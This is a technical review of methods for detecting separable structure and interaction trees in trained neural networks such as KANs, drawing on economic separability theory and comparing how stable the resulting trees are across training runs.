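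They then estimated the mixed derivative in eight ways, four using the corners of rectangles and four using the network's exact derivatives. For each method, they set the threshold so that no function with an interaction passed as a sum. The only remaining mistakes were sums that the method missed, so the last column below can be calculated from the accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of true sums found |
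|---|---|---|
| Four corners, all pairs of test points | 86.5% | 73% |
| The same, divided by the rectangle's area | 76.5% | 53% |
| Four corners, one fixed at the medians | 72.6% | 45% |
| The same, divided by the rectangle's area | 65.7% | 31% |
| Exact derivatives (four methods) | 63.4% | 27% |

The four exact methods gave identical results, so the differentiation method was not the problem. Exact differentiation gives the correct derivatives of the network, which may differ from those of the function it approximates.

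Khoo and colleagues attribute the gap to the width of the steps. An interaction can have a small mixed derivative at a point but a large effect over a wide rectangle. Wide rectangles also reduce the effect of the network's errors. If the network's output is off by at most δ at each corner, the four-corner difference is off by at most 4δ. Estimating the mixed derivative requires dividing by the area, so for a square with sides h the error bound becomes 4δ/h², which is 400δ at h = 0.1.

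The experiment was difficult for all the methods. The networks were trained on only 30 random values per input. The pieces included √|n| and the cube root of n, whose infinite slopes at zero a smooth network cannot reproduce. Because the rule allowed no false sums, a single deceptive function could also lower the threshold for all the others. The 27% therefore does not estimate how often the tree converter works, but the ranking supports using wide steps over local derivatives.

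Ibata and colleagues say that tests for zero become unreliable when the relative error in the entries of the Hessian exceeds about 10%. The network with mixed wiring in the previous section had an error of this size. Its mixed derivative, which should have been zero, was 0.2, a tenth of the curvature along each input. That was enough to fail the stricter of pykan's two thresholds for a sum.

They also report that, on the Feynman formulas, their own network's median error in mixed derivatives was about 1,200 times smaller than that of ordinary MLPs trained with Adam, the usual optimizer. Refining the MLPs after Adam with L-BFGS, a slower method, reduced the advantage to about 370 times. Better optimization alone thus made the MLPs' mixed derivatives roughly three times more accurate.

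A companion paper from the same group, *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026), shows how much the optimizer can affect the fit. Three optimizers trained the same 960-parameter model on one Feynman formula from the same starting weights. A version of Levenberg–Marquardt, a least-squares method, reached a typical error of 0.0015 in 688 seconds. L-BFGS reached 0.10 in 1,621 seconds, and Adam reached 1.8 in 151 seconds. Adam ran for the shortest time and the test covered only one formula, but a model that fits badly may only need a better optimizer.

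### Noise hides structure, and a poor fit adds it

Udrescu and colleagues argue that overfitting usually makes a network look less modular, so their program would miss a formula rather than find a false one. Separability requires mixed derivatives to be zero everywhere, which random errors are unlikely to produce. They also stopped training when the validation error began to rise, which limits overfitting.

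Their argument does not cover networks that have learned too little. For example, the nearly constant function 1 + 0.1(x₁ + x₂)² scores 0.067 for a sum and 0.060 for a product, so it passes both tests in plot_tree, although it is neither. Any smooth function passes both if one shrinks its variation enough and adds a constant. A nearly linear network also passes the symmetry test, because its gradient hardly changes direction.

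This could explain the early trees in *KAN 2.0* for sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), which showed a product of three one-variable functions. If the inputs were spread symmetrically about zero, the output had no linear correlation with x₂ or x₃, since reversing the sign of either input leaves it unchanged. The network would then probably learn the dependence on x₁ first, and a function of x₁ alone is a product with constants as the other two factors. If the inputs were all positive, a network early in training would probably output something close to the average of the target function, and a nearly constant function also gets the product label.

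The other formula, (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², fits this explanation less well. Its average is about 1.24 for inputs between −1 and 1, so a network that had learned only the average should also look like a product. However, *KAN 2.0* describes both networks as gradually gaining structure on this formula. The first trees it shows may come from a later stage of training, but it does not give the scores behind them. Undertraining is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the early product trees.

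Running the test for a sum on the early networks would help to settle this, because a nearly constant network, or one that depends only on x₁, passes as both a sum and a product, while a real product of three varying factors fails the test for a sum. Users can apply the same check to their own trees and compare the network's validation error with the error from always predicting the average. If the two errors are close, users can learn little about the data from the tree.

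### Ways to improve the tests

The most direct remedy is to add the error in the derivatives to the training loss. This requires derivative data, which most tables lack, though a physical law sometimes supplies a condition that the derivatives must satisfy. For example, *KAN 2.0* looked for conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves. An oscillator with position x and momentum p moves in the direction (p, −x), so the gradient of a conserved quantity must be perpendicular to that direction. The KAN's loss measured how far its gradient was from perpendicular.

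A loss based on slopes does not guarantee a smooth result. In another application, *KAN 2.0* trained networks to find a change of time coordinate near a black hole. The loss depended on the square of a slope, so a solution and its negative had the same loss. The MLP found a smooth solution with a loss of 10⁻⁸. The KAN followed the correct solution up to a certain radius and its negative beyond that, and its loss stayed at 10⁻³. *KAN 2.0* suggests penalizing oscillations in the splines.

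Such a penalty might add to the loss λ times the average of all the squared second derivatives. If the ripple with ε = 0.01 fits noise in the data, it lowers the mean squared error by about 0.00005. With λ = 10⁻⁶, it also adds 0.02 to the penalty, so training would remove it. The function x₁² + x₂² adds only 0.000008.

Milder ripples are harder to remove. The ripple with a height of 0.001 and seven waves raises the penalty by about as much as it lowers the squared error, roughly 0.0000005. Removing it reliably requires a larger λ, which also flattens real curvature. Since interactions are a form of curvature, a strong smoothness penalty can make a function look more separable than it is.

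Some tests can also use lower derivatives or avoid divisions that magnify errors. The mixed derivative of log|f| equals

(f × ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ − ∂f/∂x₁ × ∂f/∂x₂)/f²

Where f is 0.01, dividing by f² multiplies any error in the numerator by 10,000. Ibata and colleagues test whether the numerator is zero and leave out points where f is small. For functions of the form F(g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃)), they also check that the mixed derivative for each pair of inputs, divided by the product of the first derivatives with respect to those inputs, is the same for every pair. This check needs no third derivatives. For √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²), the ratio is −1 divided by the distance from the origin.

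The four-corner test doesn't use derivatives. Differential grouping, a method from black-box optimization, uses the same idea to divide a large problem into smaller ones. It changes x₁ by a fixed amount at two different values of x₂ and compares the resulting changes in the output. If they differ by more than a threshold, it treats the two inputs as interacting. An optimizer can usually evaluate the real function, but a test on a network also has to allow for the network's errors. For groups that share a variable, Ibata and colleagues base the threshold on the network's measured error.

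A good fit does bound the error of this test. If the network's values are within δ of the truth at all four corners, the result is within 4δ of its true value, however much the network varies between them. The rectangle must be wide enough for the interaction to exceed this error. For x₁x₂, a square with sides h gives h², which exceeds 4δ only if h > 2√δ. With δ = 0.01, the sides must be longer than 0.2. The corners must also lie where the network is accurate, which can be a problem when the inputs are correlated.

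Using more rectangles takes longer. In Khoo and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate method took 48 seconds per network, while the version with one corner fixed at the medians took 0.003 seconds. They recommend the faster version when time is short.

Khoo and colleagues tested only for sums. Generalized symmetry, which determines the shape of the tree, also has a consequence that one can check from values alone. If two settings of a module's inputs give the same output for one value of the other inputs, they should do so for every value. For example, in x₃(x₁² + x₂² + x₃), the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) for x₁ and x₂ both give 26 when x₃ = 1 and 54 when x₃ = 2.

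The inputs x₁ and x₃ fail this check. With x₂ = 0, setting (x₁, x₃) to (1, 1) or (0, √2) gives 2, but with x₂ = 3 the same settings give 11 and about 14.7. The check can wrongly reject a real module if two different values of its intermediate quantity give the same output. If the output always rises or always falls as that quantity increases, the check would let a user confirm a branch of the tree without relying on the network's derivatives.

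## How stable the trees are across training runs

Two networks can fit the same data equally well and still give different trees. If the function has only one correct tree, at least one of these must be wrong. Decades ago, economists studying how consumers divide goods into groups answered most of the question of when a function has only one correct tree.

### The symmetry test in economics

Economists describe a consumer's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to bundles of goods the consumer likes better. They often want to replace a group of goods, such as all foods, with a single quantity. This works if utility depends on the group only through one number, which is the same property as generalized symmetry. Economists call it separability, although it does not require a sum or a product.

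Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example of preferences that are not separable. A commuter with ten gallons of gasoline prefers a car to a bicycle, but without gasoline she would presumably prefer the bicycle. No single number computed from cars and bicycles can replace both, because their relative value depends on gasoline.

Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, credit the idea to two economists who arrived at it independently, Leontief (1947), in *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables*, and Sono, whose work appeared in English in 1961. For a smooth utility function U, the Leontief–Sono condition is

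∂/∂x_k [(∂U/∂x_i)/(∂U/∂x_j)] = 0

for all goods i and j inside the group and every good k outside it. The ratio in brackets is the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of good j that the consumer would give up for a little more of good i.

The tree converter's symmetry test checks the same thing. The ratios of the slopes within a group determine the line on which the gradient lies, so if no outside input changes the ratios, none can move the gradient off that line. The formulas differ only in that a ratio is undefined where its denominator is zero.

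The economic definition is slightly stricter than the formula because it requires the consumer to rank bundles within the group in the same order whatever else she has. The function x₃(x₁² + x₂² + x₃) violates this if x₃ can be negative, because a larger x₁² + x₂² then lowers the output. But x₁ and x₂ still form a module, because the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ change sign together and their ratio stays the same.

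### When two modules overlap

Any two modules in a tree are either nested or have no inputs in common, but some functions have modules that partly overlap. For example, the volume of a box is x₁x₂x₃, which one can compute from the area x₁x₂ and the side x₃, or from the area x₂x₃ and the side x₁. So {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} are both modules, but no tree can show both because they partly overlap.

In "The Structure of Utility Functions" (1968), the economist W. M. Gorman proved that this happens only in functions with a particular form. Suppose A and B are modules that share some inputs, and neither contains the other. Under the conditions discussed below, the function depends on the inputs in A and B only through a sum of three terms:

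g₁(inputs only in A) + g₂(shared inputs) + g₃(inputs only in B)

The union, intersection and symmetric difference of A and B are therefore modules, and so are the differences A \ B and B \ A.

For three inputs and a smooth function, the proof is short. Write f₁ for the slope along x₁, f₁₂ for the mixed derivative in x₁ and x₂, and so on. If x₁ and x₂ form a module, then f₁ = r f₂, where r does not depend on x₃. If x₂ and x₃ form a module, then f₂ = s f₃, where s does not depend on x₁. Differentiating these equations gives

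f₁₃ = r f₂₃ and f₁₂ = s f₁₃ = rs f₂₃

But f₁ is also equal to rs f₃, and differentiating that with respect to x₂ gives

f₁₂ = rs f₂₃ + f₃ × ∂(rs)/∂x₂

The two expressions for f₁₂ agree only if the last term is zero. So wherever f₃ is not zero, the ratio f₁/f₃ = rs does not depend on x₂, and x₁ and x₃ also form a module. Since r contains only x₁ and x₂, and s only x₂ and x₃, the dependence on x₂ can cancel only if r = a(x₁)/b(x₂) and s = b(x₂)/c(x₃). The three slopes are then in the ratio a(x₁) : b(x₂) : c(x₃), so f is a function of a sum of three one-variable functions. For the box, the slopes are in the ratio 1/x₁ : 1/x₂ : 1/x₃, and the sum is log x₁ + log x₂ + log x₃.

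*On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle* (Denti and Pomatto, 2024) states a version that needs no derivatives. This version requires every input to range over an interval and every function to be continuous and strictly increasing in each argument. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) proves a counterpart for preferences over gambles and uses it to reduce the number of questions an analyst must ask a decision-maker.

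The overlap is essential to the result. Blackorby and colleagues point out that the additive form does not follow when there are only two groups. Bergstrom's example is f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂². If this were F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)) with F increasing, then f(1, 1) = f(3, 0) = 3 and f(3, 2) = f(8, 1) = 17 would imply f(1, 2) = f(8, 0), but the values are 7 and 8. This check uses only outputs, so it can also test a module's label without using the network's derivatives.

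### Where the theorem fails

The theorem can fail when an input has no effect on the output, as with x₄ in f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = x₁x₃ + x₂. The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a module because nothing else affects the output. The inputs x₃ and x₄ also pass the symmetry test, as any input does when paired with an irrelevant one. These two groups overlap in x₃, so the theorem implies that x₁ and x₂ form a module. They do not, because the ratio of their slopes is x₃, which is outside the pair.

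Economists exclude such cases by requiring, roughly, that each group of goods matters whatever the amounts of the others. *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities* reports that the rule for unions holds without this requirement but the rule for differences does not. The example violates the rule for differences, since x₁ and x₂ are what remains of the first group after removing the second. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives further counterexamples using a weaker definition of separability.

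An irrelevant input has no correct place in a tree. A trained network usually still gives it a tiny effect, which differs from run to run. Removing irrelevant inputs before drawing the tree therefore eliminates one source of disagreement between runs that is unrelated to the function.

### One standard tree, several drawings

If the theorem's conditions hold, every function has one standard tree. To build it, one lists all the modules and discards any that partly overlap another. The remaining modules are nested or separate, so they fit into a single tree. Where overlapping modules have been discarded, the tree has a point with three or more branches, which the function combines by generalized separability. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, no pairing of these branches is more correct than another.

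For sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), the only modules are the single inputs, the pair x₂ and x₃, and the full set, so a tree does not have to leave any out. If two runs give different trees for this function, at least one of the trees is wrong.

The tree converter does not always draw the standard tree, even from an exact formula. Consider x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄. Its standard tree has three branches at the root: the pair x₁ and x₂, the input x₃ and the input x₄. Working through the greedy merging by hand gives a different result for each of these orders:

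| Order of the inputs | Modules below the root |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | none |
| x₃, x₁, x₄, x₂ | (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) |
| x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | (x₁, x₂, x₄) |

In the first order, x₁ and x₂ pass the symmetry test, but the program then adds x₃ and x₄ to the same group, so the pair no longer appears as its own group. In the third, x₄ joins the pair and x₃ stays outside. Every module in the table is real, but someone who saw only the second tree might conclude that x₃ and x₄ have a special connection, when each contributes a separate term.

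The order of the inputs normally stays the same between training runs. If the thresholds and sample points also stay the same, the converter performs the same calculation each time, so changing the seed can change the tree only by changing the network. The thresholds and the merging determine how much a small difference between networks changes the tree.

For example, suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with all inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two training runs produce

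Run 1: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.007x₁x₃

Run 2: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.010x₁x₃

The errors are about 0.2% and 0.3% of the typical output. In the first network, the symmetry score for x₁ and x₂ is 0.0008, below the threshold of 0.001, so the tree is flat. In the second, the score is 0.0012, above the threshold, so x₁ does not join x₂. It joins x₃ instead, with which it has a score of zero, and the tree shows x₁ and x₃ as a module.

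A threshold of 0.01 would have given the flat tree both times, and it is still well below the score of a real interaction of ordinary strength. For example, x₁ and x₃ do not form a module in x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and their score is about 0.24. A weak interaction would be harder to tell from an error in the fit, whatever the threshold.

### Direct evidence

*KAN 2.0* warns about seeds and thresholds but gives no rates, and none of the other works discussed here reports how often two training runs produce the same tree.

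The closest evidence is that *KAN 2.0* obtained four correct trees from a KAN and an MLP on two short formulas. A method that found the correct tree only half the time would get all four right about once in 16 attempts. Short formulas also allow few trees. Three inputs allow only four, one flat and three that join a pair first. Four inputs allow 26 and eight allow 660,032, so agreement between runs would be much stronger evidence on a larger formula.

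### Runs that select different inputs or different laws

*KAN 2.0* reports two other experiments in which the seed changed what a KAN learned. One used the formula for relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is the mass at rest, v the speed and c the speed of light. To make the task easier, the user also supplied two standard physics quantities, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²), which reduce the formula to m₀γ.

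With seed 0, the KAN found a solution with two active edges and a loss of 10⁻⁶. With seed 1, it also used β, which gave three active edges and a loss of 10⁻⁴. *KAN 2.0* attributes this to γ being close to 1 + β²/2 at low speeds. The two differ by 0.00004 at a tenth of the speed of light, but at half the speed of light, γ is 1.155 and the approximation gives 1.125.

Gorman's theorem does not cover this disagreement because it applies to functions whose inputs can vary independently. Here β determines γ, so the data contain no cases where one changes without the other. The formulas m₀γ and m₀/√(1 − β²) match on every possible data point, but the first has a tree with m₀ and γ and the second has a tree with m₀ and β. Strong correlations between inputs cause a milder form of the same problem, because training barely constrains the network's output where data are scarce.

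*KAN 2.0* chooses between β and γ by testing both options. Starting from a KAN that used both variables, the user removed γ and retrained, which gave a typical test error of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. Removing β instead gave 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. A user whose seeds produce different trees could similarly train one network with each structure built in and compare the errors.

In the second experiment, the networks looked for conserved quantities of an oscillator that moves in two dimensions, with positions x and y and momenta p_x and p_y. Three seeds gave three different answers:

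| Conserved quantity | Formula | Inputs that combine first |
|---|---|---|
| Energy along x | (x² + p_x²)/2 | x with p_x |
| Energy along y | (y² + p_y²)/2 | y with p_y |
| Angular momentum | xp_y − yp_x | x with p_y, and y with p_x |

All three are correct. The training loss required only that the output stay constant as the oscillator moves, and many functions satisfy this. Total energy, for example, is also conserved, and because it is a sum of four squares, it would give a flat tree. Different seeds led to different correct answers, which a count of matching trees would have wrongly recorded as instability. In ordinary regression, the data specify the output at each point, so several answers are possible only where there are gaps in the data.

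### Runs with different errors

Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, tested far more seeds. Their networks predicted the air pressure at a point on a wing section from three inputs: the speed relative to the speed of sound, the angle of the wing and the position of the point. The data came from 98 flow simulations, 39 of which were used for training. The seed set the starting weights and the order in which the network received the data.

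Jaraiz and colleagues trained the KAN with 468 seeds. For the MLP, they report 280 seeds in the text but 334 in a caption. The MLP's validation error varied relatively little, whereas some seeds gave the KAN a very large error. The KAN was also sensitive to settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Only 312 of 2,472 randomly chosen combinations of settings produced a network that converged.

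These results cover only one task and a KAN built from Chebyshev polynomials instead of the splines that pykan uses. They also measure only the error. A user can easily spot and discard runs with a large validation error, so the failed seeds would do little harm. But stable trees require the good runs to agree with one another, and the two networks for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ show that similar errors do not guarantee this. The MLP's trees may also vary between runs even though its error is steady. Its activation function has a second derivative that jumps at zero, so it is poorly suited to tests that rely on second and third derivatives.

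### Runs that give different formulas

In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) studied how software turns a trained KAN into a formula. The standard method handles each edge separately and picks the known function that best fits its curve. Several functions often fit almost equally well, so a small change in the curve can change which one is picked. Sovrano and colleagues proposed a greedy "in-context" method that tries each candidate in the full network, briefly retrains, and keeps the one that gives the lowest overall loss.

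Both methods were tested on ten Feynman formulas with three seeds each. The seed determined the starting weights and the train-test split. The table covers three of the ten Feynman formulas and gives the mean squared error on test data of the formulas each method produced, with the standard deviation over seeds.

| Feynman formula | Edge by edge | In context |
|---|---|---|
| I.13.4 | 1,310 ± 2,210 | 0.74 ± 0.39 |
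| I.12.1 | 107 ± 143 | 0.072 ± 0.022 |
| I.12.4 | 0.00046 ± 0.00037 | 0.00012 ± 0.00003 |

For I.13.4, the standard deviation is nearly the maximum possible for three positive numbers with that mean, so one seed must account for almost all the error. Both methods start from the same kind of trained KAN but convert it differently. Most of the variation between seeds on I.13.4 and I.12.1 therefore came from the conversion rather than the training.

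The tree converter also turns continuous measurements into yes-or-no choices, one test at a time, so it could similarly amplify small differences. Sovrano and colleagues did not measure this, but they compared errors and inspected the formulas by eye. Formulas that look different can still group their inputs identically. Their proposed future work includes measuring structural agreement, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one expression tree into another.

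### Runs that agree on the error but not on the behavior

In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) built known functions into training. Each edge of their network can use a spline, a set of ready-made functions such as sine and logarithm, or both, and training determines which to switch off. They repeated most experiments with ten seeds.

Bagrow and Bongard's most relevant result concerns a simulated ecosystem with a plant, a herbivore and a carnivore whose numbers change chaotically. They trained the networks to predict the next state from the current one, then let them run freely and estimated the leading Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearly identical starting states drift apart. The correct value is 0.0081, and zero would mean no chaos. The table shows the range of the middle half of the estimates across seeds.

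| Network | Error of one-step prediction | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KAN | 0.000037 to 0.000067 | 0.0009 to 0.0086 |
| Network with built-in functions, no sparsity penalty | 0.000049 to 0.000056 | 0.00002 to 0.0093 |

In the second row, the errors are almost the same, but the exponents range from almost no chaos to slightly too much. The exponent depends on the learned function's slopes along its path, and small errors in those slopes accumulate over many steps. A tree also depends on derivatives, including higher ones, so this row is the best indication here that equally accurate runs could yield different trees. It is only an analogy, because the symmetry test takes a median over separate points and does not accumulate errors along a path.

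Other results from Bagrow and Bongard vary even more but have less bearing on trees. One version of their network explained between 27% and 92% of the variance in sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 across the middle half of the seeds, but that function has only one input, so it has no groups to find. When they trained on sin(x)/x without 1/x among the ready-made functions, a spline learned 1/x almost exactly with three of five seeds.

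Their main measure of interpretability, symbolic fidelity, is the share of active edges whose curves match a short formula. Both this measure and the choice of functions on the edges describe the inside of the network. The tree does not depend on the network's internals, so unstable edges do not imply an unstable tree.

### An experiment that would measure tree stability

A direct test would start with formulas whose standard trees are known. These formulas should include a function built from pairs, a module of three inputs that contains no smaller module, a sum of at least three parts, and a function with an irrelevant input. For each formula, one would train a KAN and a smooth MLP, each with about 100 seeds. If the true success rate were 80%, the measured rate would usually fall within eight percentage points of it.

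The rest of the experiment needs no further training, because one can save the networks and convert each repeatedly with different thresholds, sample points and input orders. Four inputs have only 24 possible orders, so one can try them all. Converting the exact formula the same way shows how much the converter's output varies when there is no fitting error. Variation across orders for one network comes from the merging, and variation across thresholds shows how close the scores lie to the cut-off. Any remaining variation between seeds, with everything else fixed, comes from the networks.

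Biologists often compare evolutionary trees using the Robinson–Foulds distance, which counts the groups of leaves that appear in one tree but not the other. It ignores single leaves and the full set, since every tree contains them. Counting identical trees would be too crude, because two large trees that differ in only one detail would not count as a match.

For example, the correct tree for the eight-variable function in *KAN 2.0* has six groups: four pairs and two sets of four. Suppose one network's errors cause x₁ and x₂ to fail the symmetry test, while every other test gives the correct result. The converter then finds the other three pairs and the set (x₅, x₆, x₇, x₈). But it can't build (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), because it would first have to combine just one of x₁ and x₂ with another group, and every such combination fails. It therefore attaches x₁, x₂ and the pair (x₃, x₄) directly to the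 root.

The resulting tree has four groups, all of which also appear in the correct tree. The correct tree has two more, (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), so the distance is 2. Dividing by the ten groups in the two trees combined gives 0.2, where 0 means the trees are identical and 1 means they have no groups in common. One wrong test removed both groups, because the program never tested the set of four, which would have passed.

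The experiment should report the distance to the correct tree as well as the distance between runs. ReLU networks give a flat tree for every seed, so the distance between runs would be zero even though the tree would contain no information about the function.

When the correct tree is unknown, as with real data, a user could train 20 networks, discard those with high validation error, and count how many of the remaining trees contain each group. Any two groups that each appear in more than half of these trees must appear together in at least one, so they cannot partly overlap. All such groups therefore fit into a single tree. Groups that appear in fewer trees may reflect the random seed more than the data.

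Gorman's theorem also provides a check on a single network. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.006x₂(x₁ − x₃), again with inputs between −1 and 1, the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃) each score 0.0007 and pass the symmetry test at the default threshold. In any function that meets the theorem's conditions, x₁ and x₃ must then form a module too, but that pair scores 0.0014 and fails. At least one of the three results is therefore wrong, and the user should try a different threshold or a better fit before trusting the tree.

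## How much separable structure real data contain

Researchers have tested the tree converter and AI Feynman mainly on formulas they knew to contain separable parts. A biologist or economist with a table of measurements does not know whether the data have such parts. A tree can help them only if some groups of inputs affect the output through a single number and the tests for separability can handle all the inputs in the table.

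### Reasons to expect a tree

Udrescu and Tegmark list six properties that scientific formulas often have: physical units, low polynomial degree, smoothness, symmetry, separability, and composition from elementary functions that typically take at most two arguments. An interaction tree displays the last three. Researchers still disagree about why these properties are so common. Selection may be part of the reason, because textbooks print the laws that people managed to write down.

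*KAN 2.0* recommends looking for modules in chemistry and biology as well as physics, but its applications all come from physics, and it leaves larger problems and other sciences to future work.

Even in physics, the amount of structure varies. One application in *KAN 2.0* predicts the stress in an elastic material from its deformation F, a table of nine numbers. One component of the stress is

0.42 × (F₁₁F₂₁ + F₁₂F₂₂ + F₁₃F₂₃)

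This is a sum over three pairs of inputs, so it has a simple tree. Another component is

0.42 × (F₁₁² + F₁₂² + F₁₃² − 1) + 0.28 × log(det F)

The logarithm of the determinant, det F, makes each of the nine entries interact with every other, so this component cannot be written as a sum of functions of separate groups of inputs.

### Compositional sparsity

In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) make a much more general argument, attributing the success of deep networks to compositional sparsity. A function of n inputs is compositionally sparse if one can build it from parts that each take only a few inputs, with the number of parts growing no faster than a polynomial in n.

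Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. They do this by translating the computation into a circuit of logic gates. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, proves a version for any fixed precision in which each part has at most three inputs.

This property greatly reduces the network size needed. To approximate a function of n inputs to within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε⁻ⁿ parameters, while a deep network that follows the function's structure needs about nε⁻². For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 10 billion parameters compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

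However, compositional sparsity does not guarantee an interaction tree. The parts form a directed acyclic graph, in which one value can feed several later parts, whereas each input in an interaction tree belongs to only one branch. For example, the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₃ is very sparse because computing it takes three multiplications and two additions, each with two inputs. But x₁ and x₃ each appear in two products, and no group of two or three inputs forms a module.

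Compositional sparsity is also too common to distinguish functions that have a tree of separable subfunctions from those that do not. A network of moderate size is a sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it is compositionally sparse whether its weights are trained or random. In Poggio's construction, the parts handle single bits, which need not correspond to any quantity that a scientist would recognize.

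A function can also have many sparse decompositions, and Danhofer and colleagues leave open which one a network learns. Poggio's example is a product of eight numbers, computed by multiplying the numbers in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one number remains. Any other pairing gives the same product, so the standard tree from the previous section has eight branches at the root and no inner modules.

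Finding a decomposition can also be hard. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples. Many kinds of sparse function are easier to learn, but training may not find a sparse circuit even when one exists.

Data can also have simple structure that an interaction tree does not show. In a multi-index model, the output depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs. If it depends on two sums that each contain every input, with unrelated weights, the function's interaction tree has no inner modules.

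### How a weak interaction removes a tree

A function with no special structure has a flat tree. For example, a quadratic function of four inputs has six interaction terms, one for each pair. It can be written as a function of x₁ and x₂ plus a function of x₃ and x₄ only if four of those terms have coefficients of exactly zero. Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range will almost never meet this condition. Generalized symmetry is a weaker condition, but Udrescu and colleagues point out that a generic function doesn't satisfy it either.

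Real interactions may be weak without being exactly zero. The function

f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + d·x₁x₃

shows what happens as an interaction grows from nothing. When d is 0, the tree has two modules, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), and the root adds their outputs. For any other d, the ratio of the slopes along x₁ and x₂ is (x₂ + d·x₃)/x₁, which depends on x₃, so the pair is no longer a module. The pair x₃ and x₄ fails for the same reason. The exact tree therefore goes from two modules to none, however small d is.

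The software tolerates a small d, up to a limit that depends on the test. When all inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the symmetry score for either pair is about 0.2d for small d. The score for a sum is d/3, since the multiplied pairs in *Interprebility 5*, whose coefficients are 1, score about a third. The table uses the default thresholds from the MetaBox documentation. Its last column gives the typical error, relative to the typical output, of the best model that keeps the two pairs separate.

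| Test | Accepts the two pairs if d is below | Error from ignoring the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry test in plot_tree | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| detect_separability | 0.02 | 1.4% |
| test_separability, run alone | 0.03 | 2.1% |
| Test for a sum in plot_tree | 0.3 | 21% |

At d = 0.01, the converter draws a flat tree, but both separability commands report a sum of two pairs. The lenient limit of 0.3 never matters here, because the pairs have already disappeared from the tree.

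In the first version of AI Feynman, the limit on d depends on how well the network fits. If the network's error is 0.1% of the typical output, the program splits the function when d is below about 0.014. If the error is 0.001%, d must be below 0.00014. A more accurate network can therefore produce a tree with fewer splits.

No threshold is correct for every purpose. An engineer might accept a 1.4% error to get two independent modules, while a physicist looking for a small deviation from a known law would not. Reporting how strong an interaction is, or the range of thresholds over which a branch remains, is more informative than reporting a single tree.

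### Fitting separable models directly

The third approach builds separability into the model, so there is no need to look for it afterward. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, propose Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), whose prediction is a sum of stages. Each stage has the form

λ₊ p₁(x₁)p₂(x₂)…p_n(x_n) − λ₋ q₁(x₁)q₂(x₂)…q_n(x_n)

where every p and q is a positive function of one input. A larger factor then always makes its product larger, which would not hold if the other factors could be negative.

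Each one-variable function is a step function. Training starts with constants and repeatedly splits the range of one input wherever this reduces the error most. The next stage fits the remaining errors, and the program then readjusts the λ's of all the stages together.

Liu and Hiabu chose products because additive summaries can hide strong effects. They simulated data from x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), where x₃ varies independently with an average of −1. A partial dependence plot, a common way to explain a model, shows the average prediction for each value of x₁. In this example x₁ has a strong effect, but the plot is a flat line at zero because 1 + x₃ averages zero. The curves from TSL's separate products recovered the quadratic shape of x₁'s effect.

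They then compared models on 27 tabular datasets, both real and simulated, from a public benchmark. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an additive model that also allows interactions between pairs of inputs. SepALS is an older sum-of-products model that uses smooth functions. The black-box models are three large ensembles of decision trees. The table gives typical prediction errors on six of the datasets. For TSL and SepALS, it shows the better of two versions.

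| Dataset | EBM | TSL | SepALS | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 17.7 |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 624 | 682 | 369 |
| Miami house prices | 91,777 | 89,693 | 95,687 | 82,325 |
| California house prices | 48,866 | 49,376 | 62,162 | 44,971 |
| Red wine quality | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.611 | 0.541 |
| Toxicity to fish | 0.947 | 1.114 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

Among the interpretable models, SepALS had the lowest error on 13 of the 27 datasets, TSL on 5 and EBM on 5. The two models that use sums of products, SepALS and TSL, therefore did best on two-thirds of the datasets. The comparison favors them somewhat, because Liu and Hiabu ran several versions of these models and only one EBM. Liu and Hiabu also used a single split into training and test data, so small differences in error are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

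These results suggest that a few products describe many tables reasonably well, but they do not show that the tables have interaction trees. A single product of one-variable functions is multiplicatively separable, but a sum of several products usually isn't, because the same inputs appear in each product. The social mobility data come closest to being separable. Earlier research found them to be additive on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a product, and SepALS fitted them best with at most two products.

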